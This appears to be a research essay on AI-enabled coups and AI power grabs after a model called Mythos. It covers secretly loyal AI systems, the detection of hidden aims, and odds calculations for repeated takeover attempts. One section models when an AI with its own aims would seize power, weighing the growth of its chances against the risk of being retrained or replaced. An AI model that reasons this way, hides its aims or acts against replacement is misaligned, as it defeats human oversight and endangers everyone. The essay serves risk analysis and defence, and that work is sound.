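*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI-enabled coups became a more realistic threat with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Disrupting important systems would take fewer people with such a model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and gave companies that run critical infrastructure early access to repair their defences. That gives defenders a head start, but it also lets a private company decide who gets to defend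 themselves. The post suggests that plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate such a company.

The same defences could help against AI power grabs, provided that the defenders' systems don't share the attackers' aims. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can hide aims of their own. A company could put a large research effort into teaching a system to pass particular tests, whereas a system with its own aims would have to work out how to pass them unaided. If he is right, methods for detecting secret loyalties might be ready before the first capable AI system tries to hide its own aims.

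### When people would use AI to seize power

Under the break-even formula, a plotter with more to lose needs better odds before acting. Filan pointed out that the heads of AI companies have a lot to lose because their lives are already comfortable. They would also have to worry that an AI system trained to be secretly loyal to them was pursuing its own aims.

Suppose a chief executive would lose four times as much from failure as he would gain from success, which puts his threshold at 80%. If his plan has an 83% chance of working with a loyal AI system, he acts. But a 5% chance that the system is disloyal lowers his overall chance to 79%, and he doesn't. (This treats a disloyal system as no worse than an ordinary failure. If it's worse, he needs even better odds.)

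Davidson wasn't fully convinced. A company that has decided to sell its AI widely has already accepted some risk of disloyalty, and he doubted that training the system to be loyal to one person would add much to it. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to push the system into the army faster than otherwise planned, and that fear of disloyalty might prevent this.

An executive might also fear that, if the company kept a copy of the model, somebody would find its secret loyalty years later with a new test. A head of state who demands obedience in public, and claims a legal right to it, runs less risk of exposure and so might act on worse odds of success than an executive would.

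A sitting leader who uses AI to escape legal limits on his power is attempting a self-coup. Roughly four in five self-coups have succeeded without AI, so a success rate of one half is also the wrong starting point for estimating his chances.

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up", and the chance of an AI takeover at about the same. He loosely explained the 10% as two steps with a chance of about 40% each, though two such steps would give 16%. The steps seem to be that a company leader tries something that extreme and that it works. On that reading, he expects about 60% of such attempts to fail, which is close to the failure rate of past coups, although he didn't derive it from coups.

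Forethought expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined plotter could get around them. The remaining attempts would come from the most determined or best-placed people, so safeguards could make a country much safer without lowering the share of attempts that succeed.

### When an AI system would act on its own aims

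An AI system has a reason to wait if its chance of taking power is growing, for example because people keep giving it more responsibility. It has a reason to hurry if its developers may soon retrain or replace it.

Let *p* be its chance of success today, *g* the amount by which that chance rises each year, and *d* the yearly risk of replacement. If replacement is as bad for the system as a failed attempt, it should simply maximise its chance of ending up with power. Acting now gives it a chance of *p*, while waiting a year gives it (1 − *d*)(*p* + *g*). It should therefore act once

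*p* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*) / *d*

or once its chance stops rising. The table shows what this means for systems that start with a 30% chance of success and gain ten percentage points a year up to a maximum of 90%.

| Yearly risk of replacement | Chance of success when the system acts | Systems that last long enough to act | Attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 74% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 53% | 10% |
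| 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

With a 10% yearly risk of replacement, the systems wait six years, nearly half of them never act, and those that do usually succeed. With a 20% risk, they act after one year and usually fail, even though the defences and the systems' abilities are the same. A failure rate for AI power grabs would therefore depend partly on how often developers replaced their systems.

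Carlsmith expects a similar contrast over time, with many failed attempts by weaker systems and fewer by more capable ones. The formula assumes that a system knows its odds and wants to avoid being replaced, and either assumption could be wrong.

In this example, replacing systems more often lowers each one's overall chance of taking power, from 48% with a 10% yearly risk of replacement to 30% with a 50% risk. This does not necessarily mean that developers should replace systems as often as possible, because more systems would then come into use over the same period, and if they all have the same flaw, each of them may try to take power.

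### Ten attempts

A 50% chance of failure offers little protection against repeated attempts. If ten independent attempts each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. For *n* independent attempts that each fail with probability *f*, the chance that all of them fail is *f*ⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt fails | Chance that all 10 fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
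|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 80% | 11% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Defenders would need about a 99% chance of defeating each attempt to have a 90% chance of surviving ten. No country's coup record comes close to showing that level of protection. Even Venezuela's 13 failures in 13 attempts would be fairly likely if each attempt had a 5% chance of success.

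But attempts on the same target are rarely independent. Suppose the world's defences are equally likely to be good, so that each attempt fails 95% of the time, or bad, so that each fails only 5% of the time. A single attempt still has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 30%. If the defences are bad, the first attempt will probably succeed. This dependence therefore improves the odds of surviving a long series of attempts without making the first any safer.

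Both sides can also learn from a failed attempt. Defenders might repair the weakness that allowed it, or later AI systems might learn from published accounts of what went wrong. The table compares these possibilities. In every row, the first attempt has an even chance of failing.

| Assumption | Chance that all 10 attempts fail |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 0.1% |
| Defences are equally likely to be good or bad | 30% |
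| Each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success | 29% |
| Each failure adds five points to the next attempt's chance of success | 1 in 2.8 million |

A failed coup may make the next one more likely to fail, because officers expect the same result. Those expectations would not hold back AI systems that need no human help, so any lasting benefit from a failed AI attempt would have to come from better defences.

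The calculation matters most for power grabs by AI systems themselves, because thousands of systems could be in a position to attempt one. Far fewer people could stage an AI-enabled coup in any one country, but there are many countries. Davidson thinks the danger is especially high in autocracies such as China and Russia, whose rulers already have much of the power they would need.

### One country for a week, or the whole world for good

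Bolivia has had 23 coup attempts, and 11 of them succeeded. So many could succeed only because each one left a government that somebody else could overthrow, whereas permanent disempowerment of humanity could happen only once.

Any future list of AI power grabs compiled while humans were still in control would contain no permanent takeovers, whatever the true odds. The list would still be useful if it were long, because a long run of failures would be unlikely if each attempt had an even chance of success. If it were short, researchers would learn more from studying how close each attempt came and why it failed than from counting the failures.

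An AI power grab also has to achieve much more than a coup does. If an AI system took over one government for a week, that would count as a success under the seven-day rule. But the system might lose control within a year, as some juntas do, and every other government would still be in place.

The extra requirements make an AI power grab less likely to succeed than a coup, but an AI's ability to act without human help makes success more likely. The table gives invented probabilities for each step of an AI power grab that starts in one powerful state, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

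| Step | AI still needs human help | AI can replace humans |
|---|---|---|
| Takes control of the state | 50% | 90% |
| Keeps control against attempts to reverse it | 60% | 90% |
| Extends control permanently to the rest of the world | 20% | 70% |
| All three | 6% | 57% |

In the first column, the chance of permanent disempowerment is far below the coup success rate, even though the first step is as likely to succeed as a coup. In the second column, it is slightly above the coup success rate. AI power grabs could therefore be more or less likely to succeed than coups.

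The mismatch is smaller for AI-enabled coups, because they too can succeed by taking over a single state. But their results might last much longer. Forethought argues that a ruler could replace even close allies with AI and use it to stay in power indefinitely. Counter-coups need officers who command troops, and such a ruler might have none. If the state led the world in AI, the ruler might also be able to dominate other countries.

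An AI-enabled coup could also turn into an AI power grab. A plotter might rely on systems that only seem loyal, and Forethought thinks such a coup could succeed for a while before the systems took power themselves. If the systems waited eight days, the human plotter's coup would count as a success under the seven-day rule.

### What carries over from coups

Coup research is still useful for identifying what decides whether an attempt succeeds. The table lists four factors that matter in a coup and, for each, suggests what to monitor as governments and companies adopt AI.

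| What matters in a coup | What to watch for an AI power grab | What to watch for an AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Whether others cooperate | How much of the army, the power supply and industry can run without people | Whether one person can command enough military AI systems to seize the state |
| Who guards the state | Whether the defenders' AI systems could share a flaw with the attackers' | Whether the army buys AI from several companies, and whether one company's systems can stop another's |
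| What officers expect | Whether people can check an AI system's reports against other sources | Whether most officers rely on the same AI adviser |
| When plotters act | How quickly systems gain responsibility, and how often developers replace them | How likely auditors are to find a secret loyalty |

Governments can change several of these conditions before anyone attempts a coup. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from multiple companies and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that AI companies give outside auditors access to their models and training data, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

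Forecasters can track the same conditions without waiting for an attempt. If a country bought all its military AI from one company, put it under one office and removed the human crews, an AI-enabled coup there would become more likely to succeed, even if the country had never had a coup.
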